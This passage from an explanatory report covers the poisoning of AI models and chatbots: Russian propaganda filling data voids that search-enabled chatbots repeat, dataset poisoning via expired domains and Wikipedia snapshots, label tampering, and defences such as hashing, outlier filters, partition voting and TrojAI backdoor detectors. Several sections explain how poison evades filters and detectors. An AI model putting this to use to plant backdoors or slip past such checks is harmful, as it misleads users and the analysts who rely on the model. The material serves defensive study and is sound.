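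That argument works better against the training route than against the search route. A network that publishes millions of articles can fill a data void on purpose, or create one by inventing an event. An analysis in Lawfare described the two working together, with a story spreading through fringe sites until it dominates the search results for its own distinctive terms. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone may create a void artificially. A chatbot's answers can't show whether the publisher intended to influence chatbots. The test was also small, with 13 questions, all in English and asked on one day.

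Later audits suggest that the choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models did give the Kremlin's view, they challenged it more than half the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a smaller test carried out with NewsGuard itself, also found that chatbots mostly rejected false stories from foreign states, though the AI summaries above search results did somewhat worse.

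The results were very different when the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that studies online falsehoods, asked only about data voids. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims. Both models repeated the claim in about 70 percent of their answers. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent of cases and presented it as true in 28 percent, compared with 20 percent and 48 percent for Mistral. Claude therefore presented the claim as true in about one in five of all its answers, and Mistral in about one in three.

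The think tank Demos tested another Russian source and got results between these extremes. It examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a sanctioned organisation founded by the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52 percent refuted them.

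Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6 percent of the answers in Russian, 9.8 percent of those in English and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian. They appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where data voids should have been least likely, so data voids don't fully explain the pattern. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of these citations, and most of the rest went to open Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified a source's links to a state. Citations also did not increase before the vote, so the researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how assistants choose sources and not to a coordinated campaign.

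Together, the audits strongly support the view that a chatbot with a search tool will often repeat a planted claim if nobody else has written about the subject. They give little support to the idea that the Pravda network has changed models' answers in general. Most of the audits tested chatbots with search on, so they can't show how much of a false answer came from the model's weights.

### What each route would do to an analyst's tool

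Intelligence questions are often narrow. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which Russian state media had reported but GDI says did not happen. Some of Mistral's eight answers stated that there was no evidence of it, and others that the village had fallen. Claude attributed the report to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. An analyst might ask a question like this every day, so the rate of under 10 percent in the largest audit is probably too low for such work. GDI's 70 percent is probably too high, because GDI chose subjects on which it already knew that dubious claims existed.

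Suppose an agency's tool reads port notices and shipping news and writes a daily summary. If someone publishes a false notice that a harbour is closed to large ships, the tool could report the closure the same day. The error would affect only questions about that harbour, and it would probably stop once the agency removed the notice from the search index. An analyst could also open the notice and judge it.

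A backdoor in the tool's weights, by contrast, could affect a summary of honest notices if one of them contained the trigger, and the summary would still cite genuine sources. The fault would last until the agency replaced or retrained the model. With the backdoors that researchers have shown to work in pretraining, the summary would turn into nonsense or German, which would be a nuisance but would not mislead anyone. A backdoor that quietly left out one ship would be much worse. None of these experiments has demonstrated one, and, as with image detectors, an insider would be better placed to try it than an outsider.

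The Pravda network also shows how a summary can make weak evidence look strong. If 20 of its sites republish one defence ministry statement, a tool that counts websites will find 20 confirmations of a single claim. A better tool would trace the copies back to the statement and count them once.

### Defences for each route

Keeping planted text from affecting a model's weights has to start before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. Such filtering does not help a model that is already trained, and it would not catch a planted comment on a respectable website. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from cruder kinds of poison that readers would notice anyway,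 such as gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of planted claims about the world.

An agency can change what its tool retrieves at any time without retraining the model, but blocking known propaganda sites may help less than expected. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim was about the same in both conditions (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. One possible explanation is that other sites carried the same claims.

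Blocking also has a drawback that matters more to an intelligence agency than to the public. Analysts need to know what the Russian defence ministry is saying, even when it is false. For them it would usually be better to keep the source, label it as state media and note when no independent source confirms the claim. GDI found that Claude sometimes drew on searches that produced no citations, so checking the links under an answer is not enough to identify its sources.

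When a tool gives a suspicious answer, an engineer can ask the same question again with search switched off. If the false claim is still there, it probably comes from the model's weights. If it disappears, it more likely came from a retrieved page, which the engineer can look for in the tool's search record. The model could still contain a backdoor, because a retrieved page might contain the trigger, and switching off search would remove it. The engineer would also need to put the page back and see whether the model was summarising it or doing something that nothing on the page could explain.

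## Checking data before it is used for training

Stopping bad data before training starts takes less work than repairing a poisoned model. The main official advice on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), with the FBI, the American cyber defence agency CISA and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Most of the advice is about keeping records and verifying files, which engineers know how to do well. It is vaguer about how to recognise poisoned data, and the NSA calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor".

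### How bad data gets in

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after someone compiled the list. Some of the sites' domain names expire in the meantime, and anyone can then buy one and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named this split-view poisoning, because the compiler and the user see different pictures at the same address.

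"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculates that $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the some 400 million images on this popular list. To test whether so few could matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy, left the captions alone and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. They also bought a few expired domains, served nothing from them and logged the requests, which showed more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator showing adverts.

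Frontrunning works on sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before its article is copied stays in the snapshot, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated from edit records, without making any edits, that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5 percent of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2 percent and the highest figure was 25.3 percent. The estimates do not account for account bans or limits on editing speed, so a real attacker would poison fewer articles.

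Both methods mainly threaten the commercial models that an agency starts from and any tool it trains on public text. The agency's own imagery is more exposed to people who handle the data, including dishonest staff or intruders at the labelling companies that share the work under NGA's Sequoia contract. An agency employee with permission to edit a dataset can change it after it has passed every check. NSA tells buyers to guard data against insiders from the moment it arrives, but lists no separate risk for labelling companies, even though governments buy a lot of labelling.

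### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

A data manager's first job is to make sure nobody can change a file unnoticed. The file might be a single tile, a small square cut from a satellite picture of a harbour.

1. The satellite operator runs the tile through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. The common SHA-256 function gives 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, while a change to one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a matching code.

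2. The operator signs the hash with a private key, a secret number. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact hash. NSA recommends signature methods that should resist future quantum computers.

3. The agency records the hash, the signature, the source and the time in an append-only ledger, to which people can add entries but not change them. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Someone who rewrote an old entry would have to rewrite all the later ones too, and any copy of the ledger held elsewhere would show the difference.

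4. A labeller marks two frigates on the tile and signs the label file, which gets its own entry. If an engineer later crops the tile, the crop becomes another signed entry and the original stays where it is.

5. Before training, software recalculates every hash and checks every signature. If the database fails the check, NSA advises the agency to abort the training run and audit the whole database.

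If an intruder swaps the tile for a doctored one after step 1, the hashes no longer match, which reveals the swap. But the checks only prove that the file is the one the operator signed. A tile that shows inflatable decoys will pass, and so will a composite that somebody inserted before the operator calculated the hash. If the labeller marks the frigates as fishing boats, the wrong label carries a valid signature. The signature still shows who made the label, so the agency can pull everything else that person labelled.

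Hashing takes little computing power. At 500 megabytes a second, one processor core could hash a petabyte of imagery in about 23 days, and the work is easy to divide among many cores. Managing the keys and getting every contractor to sign every change would probably take far more effort.

A strict hash check on a web dataset also rejects harmless images, because honest websites change their pictures too. When Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images in 2023, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably just been resized or re-encoded. A looser hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it. An agency can avoid this choice by storing its own copies of the images. Hashes also only help if someone checks them. Two older face datasets came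 with hashes, but for each dataset only one in six of the popular download programs verified them.

Hashes do not protect against frontrunning because the official snapshot already contains the false edit. The remedy is a longer review period. According to Carlini and colleagues, extending it from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 percent. A subtle edit to a page that few people read could still survive.

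For web pages collected automatically, the NSA suggests trusting an image and its caption only if they appear on many sites. Material from the Pravda network would easily pass that test unless the rule counted only independent publishers.

### Looking for items that do not belong

Access controls and encryption do not stop poisoning (Sherman, 2025, *Securing data in the AI supply chain*), so someone has to examine the data itself. The usual way is to turn each image into an embedding and look for images that lie far from their neighbours. For example, if most harbour tiles lie 2 units from their tenth-nearest neighbour, a tile that lies 6 units from its own scores 6 ÷ 2 = 3, and a person should probably look at it.

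Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that simple scores of this kind work well on models that learn to match pictures with captions. These models react so strongly to a trigger that they place the poisoned images apart from all others. The researchers measured detection by ROC-AUC, which shows how well a detector ranks bad items above good ones (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). On one type of model, ROC-AUC was above 0.98 for nine of ten attacks. Clean-label poison was harder to detect, with a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on that model and 0.71 on another, although the attack mostly failed on the second.

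The researchers first had to train a model on the suspect data, which took about 100 processor-hours. Screening about 2.3 million images then took 15 minutes on four graphics processors. When they removed the most unusual 10 percent of images and trained again, most of the attacks succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, and normal accuracy hardly changed.

Deleting flagged images would harm a satellite archive more than it harmed the dataset Huang and colleagues filtered. Much of what they removed was rubbish, such as pictures with the text "this image is no longer available". In a satellite archive, the unusual images include those of the rare missile launcher that analysts most want the detector to find. An agency would have to send flagged tiles to a person instead of deleting them, which would mean reviewing a million tiles if 10 percent of a ten-million-tile archive were flagged.

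A skilled attacker can also make poison that does not stand out. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that the usual filters assume poisoned items lie far from clean ones, so an attacker can evade them by placing poisoned items close to clean data or to one another. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes an attack that, despite such filters, raised a spam detector's error rate from 3 to 24 percent with 3 percent poisoned data. In a test on small photographs in *Witches' Brew* (2020), an outlier filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisoned, compared with the 200 that removing 500 at random would have caught.

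Duplicate checks look for items that are too much alike. Hashes find exact copies with little extra computing, and embeddings find near-copies. Huang and colleagues found one birthday cake picture that appeared 798 times with the same caption in a public dataset. The repetition had created a backdoor, apparently by accident. An attacker can also repeat only a detail rather than a whole image. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes poisoned pictures that each contain a small logo and look normal individually. A commercial AI model identified the logo when the researchers showed it several pictures together and asked what they had in common, but this method takes too much computing for a large collection. Duplicate checks are also harder to use on satellite imagery, because satellites photograph the same harbour again and again and near-copies are normal.

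The best recent results come from combining several such signs. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, compared how images and captions cluster and which phrases recur, and removed items that looked suspicious on several measures. Across 19 attacks the method removed 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data on average. It also failed in ways that matter here:

- Against one attack it removed 91 percent of the poisoned items, and the attack worked as well as before because the rest were enough.
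- Another attack escaped it at every poisoning rate tested below 5 percent, and an attacker would normally want to stay below that.
- When an attacker who knew the method varied the wording of one attack's captions, the share of poison removed fell from 100 to 13 percent.
- With no poison present, it still removed 5 to 10 percent of collections from a single source and 20 percent of a mixed one. An archive fed by several satellite companies is a mixed collection.

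### Checking the labels

Having several people label the same tile is a direct defence against a dishonest labeller. Suppose that one labeller in twenty is dishonest, that three people label each tile without seeing one another's work, and that the majority decides. The dishonest labellers win only if at least two of them get the same tile, which happens about 0.7 percent of the time:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

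The calculation assumes that the three are independent. If they work for the same compromised company, or use the same compromised software, the second and third opinions add nothing.

This method triples the labelling bill, so an agency would probably use it on a sample. In the earlier example of 100,000 vehicles, a dishonest labeller marked 400 missile launchers as lorries. Relabelling a random 1,000 vehicles would reveal about four of those errors, among some 50 honest mistakes if ordinary labellers are wrong 5 percent of the time. The four would be easy to miss in a total, but easier to notice if the agency sorted the disagreements by type, because honest mistakes should go in both directions and these are all launchers labelled as lorries.

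Labeling the data a second time would also expose the umbrella attack, because its false labels hid people who were plainly visible. It would not detect clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct.

An agency can also have its own staff collect and label a small set of images, then check other data against it. For example, it can train a model on this trusted set and have a person review any purchased label to which the model assigns a very low probability. The set has to cover every sensor, season and type of vehicle, or correct labels will be flagged too. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists several attacks that no data-cleaning method had yet stopped, including backdoors triggered by an ordinary object or feature. If an attacker used a blue tarpaulin as the trigger, a trusted set of harbour tiles would not help reveal it unless some of the tiles contained one.

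NSA also suggests adding clean data until the poisoned items are so outnumbered that the model "forgets" them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest this would do little against a backdoor.

### Training in parts and taking a vote

Another approach limits the damage done by poisoned data that the methods above fail to detect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divided the training data into separate parts, trained one model on each and had the models vote. They assigned each item to a part using a number calculated from the item itself, so adding one poisoned image affects only one model and its vote.

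Suppose 50 models look at a vehicle, and 35 vote "launcher" and 15 vote "lorry". In the worst case, each poisoned image makes one model switch sides, which cuts the lead by two. Nine poisoned images leave the vote at 26 to 24. Ten produce a tie, and eleven can reverse the result. The number that the vote is certain to withstand is

(lead − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down = (20 − 1) ÷ 2 = 9

This guarantee holds whatever the attacker puts in the nine images, including clean-label poison and backdoors. If the attacker alters existing images instead of adding new ones, it covers only four, because an altered image can move from one part to another and so affect two models.

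Using more models allows a larger lead but leaves each model less data to learn from. When only the labels are in doubt, each model can still learn from all the images, using labels from just its own part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object.

| What the attacker can change | Models voting | Changes withstood for half the test images | Normal accuracy |
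|---|---|---|---|
| Images and labels | 50 | 9 | 70% |
| Images and labels | 250 | 5 | 56% |
| Labels only | 50 | 25 | 91% |
| Labels only | 250 | 124 | 90% |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89% |

A guarantee that covers only nine images in 50,000 gives very little protection. The guarantee against 392 false labels, or 0.8 percent, is more useful to an agency that trusts its satellite images but not its labelling contractor. However, the umbrella attack changed 1.5 percent, which is more than this guarantee covers.

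The loss of accuracy grows steeply on harder tasks. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the full version on 1.28 million images of 1,000 kinds of object. Accuracy fell from 52.5 percent with one model to 35.9 percent with three and 18.3 percent with sixteen. Training took less time because the models were smaller, but sixteen models took about eight times as long as one to classify the test images. The loss of accuracy would probably be smaller for a detector that has to tell only a dozen vehicle types apart, but the slower classification would cause daily delays if the detector had to run on every new satellite picture.

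Some evidence suggests that voting helps beyond what the mathematics guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker manipulated 10 percent of the examples used to teach a small language model which answers people prefer. That much poison had presumably reached every part of the data, leaving the guarantee with no value, yet a vote among 20 models cut the success rate for one target from 35.7 to 1.5 percent. The guarantee may also be too cautious because it assumes that one bad item can corrupt a whole model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead uses information from inside the models to measure the worst case for false labels. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting is already close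 to the theoretical limit for general guarantees, and the main way to improve it is to find models that learn from less data.

An agency could make voting among models more effective by dividing the training data by supplier. If five companies label the data and each company's labels train a separate model, a compromised company controls only one vote, however many labels it corrupts, and could not overturn a decision on which the other four models agree. The drawback is that each model would be trained only on the places and sensors its company had worked on.

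### What to ask of suppliers

NSA says buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate from anyone who sells them a dataset or a pretrained model, and Sherman wants organisations to check that everyone in their supply chain follows good security practice. A contract could turn that advice into specific demands:

- Original files with hashes and signatures from the earliest possible point, so that the buyer can check the delivery.
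- A code for the person who made each label, including people at subcontractors, so that the buyer can withdraw one person's work.
- For a pretrained model, the datasets and earlier models that went into it.
- Test results for the supplier's filtering. NSA asks for such evidence where possible, and a buyer could go further by planting some harmless false items and counting how many the supplier finds.
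- A duty to tell the buyer about any compromise that the supplier discovers later.

The certificate would state that the product is "free from known compromised data". The word "known" greatly weakens this assurance, because a supplier that never checked its data could sign truthfully. Spot checks do not help much either. If a dataset of a million items contains 250 poisoned ones, an inspector who examines 1,000 at random has a 22 percent chance of seeing any of them. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to examine about 12,000 items, and would still have to recognise the poisoned ones.

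A certificate gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, and having to sign one may make a careless supplier more careful. An honest supplier can still pass on a bad model. After Huang and colleagues found the birthday cake pictures, they looked for the same backdoor in a widely used model that the OpenCLIP project had trained on a larger web dataset and released. They recovered a trigger that changed the model's answer on 98.9 percent of test images. The project could have signed NSA's certificate in good faith, and a buyer who received only the finished model would have had to test it to find the backdoor.

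## Testing a finished model for a backdoor

An agency that buys a trained model often receives only a file of weights and cannot check the data used to train it. Since an accuracy test will not reveal a backdoor, engineers look for signs of tampering in the weights or search for an input that triggers the backdoor. IARPA's TrojAI programme tested both methods on thousands of models. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the programme aimed to find backdoors in completed models before anyone deployed them. IARPA gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

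### How TrojAI tested the detectors

The research teams wrote detectors, which are programs that examine a model and return the probability that it contains a backdoor. NIST ran the tests and, in most rounds, divided the models into three sets. It published a training set with the answers for developing detectors, and scored the detectors on a secret test set. Each team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, and so could tune its detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST used a secret holdout set to check for this.

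Each team submitted its detector as a single packaged file, which NIST ran on its own computers with no network connection. Reese and colleagues explain that this stopped people from studying the test models by hand and solving the problem themselves. NIST also released fewer training models as the programme went on, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored. This was more realistic, because an agency rarely has hundreds of labelled examples of the kind of model it is buying.

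At first NIST scored detectors mainly by cross-entropy:

penalty = −ln(probability given to the right answer)

A detector that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 received a penalty of 0.11. The penalty rose to 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and to 4.6 for a confident mistake that gave the right answer only 0.01. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models.

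About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, which is probably a far higher proportion than an agency would encounter. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models have backdoors, it flags 450 backdoored models and 50 clean ones, so nine in ten alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 have backdoors, it flags 9 backdoored models and 99 clean ones, so only one in twelve alarms is correct. A high score in TrojAI therefore doesn't mean that an agency could reject every flagged model.

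### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the model's parameters, without running the model on any input. A typical version has four steps:

1. Engineers collect models similar to the suspect one, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. For each layer of each model, software calculates summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight and how widely the weights vary.
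3. An ordinary classifier learns which combinations of these figures are typical of backdoored models.
4. The software calculates the same figures for the suspect model, and the classifier gives it a score.

A team from the University of California San Diego found a simple reason why some backdoors leave a trace. In an image classifier, each possible answer has its own row of weights in the last layer. If a trigger makes the model answer "lorry" whatever else is in the picture, the row for "lorry" has to respond to a much wider range of features than the others, and its weights tend to add up to more. Suppose a model has ten possible answers, and nine of the rows add up to between 18 and 22 while the row for "lorry" adds up to 34. Dixon's Q-test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

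Q = (34 − 22) ÷ (34 − 18) = 0.75

With ten values, a result above about 0.47 usually counts as significant, so this model would be worth examining more closely. The trace is clearest when the trigger works on every kind of object. A backdoor that affects only one type of missile launcher changes the model less and would probably be harder to detect.

Comparing individual weights is harder because shuffling a network's neurons along with their connections doesn't change its answers, so the same backdoor can be in different places in two model files. One remedy is to sort the weights by size before comparing them. On small networks trained from scratch to recognize handwritten digits, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On one type of image classifier in TrojAI, it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. TrojAI's later models typically started from published, pretrained weights, so the position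 of each weight carried useful information that sorting removed.

When a supplier has adapted a published model, the buyer can subtract the original weights and examine only what the supplier changed. In one team's tests, skipping this step lowered the ROC-AUC for detecting backdoors from 0.96 to 0.90 in object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.90 in models that answer questions about a text. An agency should therefore ask which model the supplier started from and get its own copy from the original developer.

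Weight analysis is also quick. In six of seven rounds, the International Computer Science Institute's detector checked all the models in less than an hour, although it needed about 34 hours for one set of object detectors. Weight analysis produces only a score, which is its main weakness as evidence. An engineer who tells a supplier that a model scored 0.8 has no trigger to show, and the supplier can reasonably reply that the model is just unusual.

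### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest change to an input that reliably forces a wrong answer. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* describes an example from the programme, an overhead picture of an aircraft parked next to a red X. A tester using trigger inversion would try to recover the X from the model alone.

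The engineer begins with a few clean pictures of aircraft and chooses a wrong answer, such as "building". The software then adds a patch to every picture:

altered picture = (1 − m) × original + m × p

Here m is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, and p holds the patch's colours. The software calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answer, adjusts the patch slightly, and repeats this many times to make the following sum as small as possible:

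distance from the answer "building" + λ × size of the patch

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large patch. Almost any model will label an aircraft as a building if the patch is large enough to cover the aircraft with a picture of a building. The engineer therefore repeats the search for every other wrong answer and compares the patch sizes. If most answers need a patch of about 900 pixels and "building" needs only 40, the model probably has a backdoor. The engineer can then paste the 40-pixel patch onto new pictures of aircraft. If the model labels those as buildings too, that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a score from weight analysis.

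The search is slow because a model with 20 possible answers has 380 pairs of right and wrong answers to check. A team led by Purdue University saved time by running each search briefly and continuing mainly with those in which the patch was shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors take even longer to check, because each picture contains many boxes that a trigger might affect. In one round, NIST allowed ten minutes for each model, while several existing methods needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes and considering only polygon-shaped patches. That restriction suited TrojAI, which used polygons, but ODSCAN might miss other kinds of trigger.

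Text needs a different approach because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. Trying every phrase is also impractical. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so testing all 28 trillion or so three-token sequences would take about 900 years at a thousand tests a second. The Purdue team's PICCOLO instead fills the unknown position with a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and adjusts the proportions until a few words stand out. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 text-classification models, its ROC-AUC was about 0.9.

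For chatbots, the same team searched for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. Its method, BAIT, relies on a side effect of training a model to produce a fixed sentence. Given the first word of that sentence, the model assigns each following word an unusually high probability, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token as the first word and flags the model if one leads to a sentence that the model is almost certain to complete, whatever the user asked. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 in tests on 125 language models.

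### Results by type of model

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in six rounds. Different teams produced the results.

| Type of model and round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detector, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detector, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware detector, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
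| Botnet traffic detector, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language model, April 2024 | not listed | 1.00 |

*Detection of backdoored models, from Reese and colleagues. A score of 0.5 is chance.*

The February 2023 round matters most for imagery analysis, because it included detectors trained on aerial photographs. Trigger inversion did much better than weight analysis in that round. The August 2022 round used only two model designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what a clean set of weights looked like. The later round mixed several designs and datasets, which probably hid the traces of the backdoors. Trigger inversion depends less on examples of similar models.

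The perfect score on language models is less impressive because NIST's test set contained only 12 models, and their backdoors produced a fixed response, word for word. Some of the models also revealed the trigger in their output. After the word "mercury", for example, one would continue with "laboratory thermometer", because this odd phrase appeared so often in its training data. For a later round, NIST trained models to answer a question correctly and then add an advertisement for an invented product, worded differently each time. BAIT looks for a fixed sentence, so it would probably be poor at detecting this kind of backdoor, or one that made a model omit a particular ship from a summary of port notices.

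### Linear probes on language models

A linear probe is a simple test that reads a model's internal state while the model is processing a text. After each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute recorded the list for the last token of many inputs. They averaged the lists from inputs that had activated the backdoor, which gave a list a, and those from all other inputs, which gave a list b. For a new input with the list h, the probe calculates

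score = (a − b) · h

and a high score means that the backdoor is probably active.

The researchers trained probes at every layer of 40 language models and recorded the best layer's ROC-AUC score for each backdoor. The mean score was 0.935 overall, 0.998 for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained to respond at any later point in the text. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers, so a monitor could raise an alert before the model generated any text. All these figures are slightly too favourable because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results.

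The more serious limitation is that the researchers already knew the trigger and needed it to produce the examples from which they calculated a. An agency can therefore use a probe to watch for a backdoor it has already found, perhaps by trigger inversion, but not to search an unfamiliar model for an unknown one.

The same institute also tried sparse autoencoders, a method that needs no labelled examples. They break a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features that a person can often interpret. The researchers found features for ideas such as quantity and music in a clean model, but none they could link to the trigger in a model with a known backdoor.

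### How the detectors failed

Many detectors learned the peculiarities of NIST's models instead of the general signs of a backdoor. In the February 2021 round, a team led by Peraton and Purdue submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones. Its next version improved on the secret models, although it did worse on the published ones. Scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so teams do not seem to have gained much from submitting repeatedly to the test set.

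Detectors also transferred poorly, even between similar tasks. NIST tested the entries from each of three early rounds on the models from the other two, all of them image classifiers. SRI International's detectors did well on the February 2021 models they were built for but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds. The Purdue team's entries transferred better as the programme went on, which suggests that experience with more kinds of model helps. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text. One weight-analysis method scored 0.96 on the object detectors of August 2022 but 0.52, about chance, on those of February 2023.

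It is hard to predict which models a detector will misjudge. NIST calculated that the settings it could vary in the February 2021 round allowed for about 900 million different models, and it had tested detectors on roughly 300 of them. An agency that buys a detector should therefore test it on the agency's own clean and deliberately backdoored models, built to resemble the model the agency is buying.

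Backdoors are also harder to detect in larger models, which have more spare capacity, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are difficult to tell from ordinary variation. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, and commercial language models can have hundreds of billions. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. This is a harsher assessment than a perfect score would suggest, but that score came from small models with easily recognised backdoors. The programme ended without solving this problem. Reese and colleagues write that IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA plan to continue the work through other programmes, but do not name the programmes.

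Weak backdoors may be harder to find than reliable ones. NIST normally admitted a language model to the April 2024 round only if each trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. The Software Engineering Institute ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models that included less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to about chance. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. But in an earlier round, the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05 on models that answer questions about a text, even though most of the weak backdoors scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on the measure of attack success.

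A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who gets many chances. If a trigger hides a vehicle in 30 percent of pictures and the vehicle appears in ten, the detector has a 97 percent chance of missing it at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), if the pictures are independent. Such a backdoor would do little to hide a ship that a satellite photographs every day, because the detector would still find the ship most of the time. It would be more useful against a chatbot with thousands of users.

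### Backdoors that nobody planted

Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts that work like backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe a model that identifies facilities in overhead images. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate pitches with schools and may mistake a base with a pitch for a school. An opponent who discovered this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it, without tampering with the training data. Dao found a similar accidental shortcut in face recognition using volunteers in sunglasses.

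Trigger inversion finds such shortcuts too, which causes false alarms. To compare these shortcuts with planted backdoors, researchers searched for effective patches on both clean and backdoored traffic-sign models. Large patches fooled both kinds of model, mainly because they hid the sign or looked like another one. The researchers then tried patches that covered only 5 to 15 percent of a sign, about the size of TrojAI's triggers. Except where the search had rediscovered a planted trigger, no patch worked more than 80 percent of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers almost always worked.

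A tester who treated every small patch that works nearly every time as probable tampering would be wrong about the OpenCLIP model with the birthday cake backdoor, which worked almost every time but was apparently an accident. Together with the finding on weak backdoors, this means that strength alone can't distinguish an attack from an accident. The difference may not matter much to a buyer, since a model that mistakes bases for schools is unsafe to use either way, but it matters a great deal if the agency wants to accuse the supplier.

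Testers can reduce false alarms by comparing the suspected trigger with the natural differences between the two kinds of object the model confuses. If a patch makes a model mistake a frigate for a fishing boat by adding something that looks like fishing gear, the model has probably just learned what fishing boats look like. That would not explain why a purple triangle caused the same mistake. The Purdue team's Ex-Ray makes this comparison inside the network, and it raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17 to 41 percent.

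### Backdoors that no practical test can find

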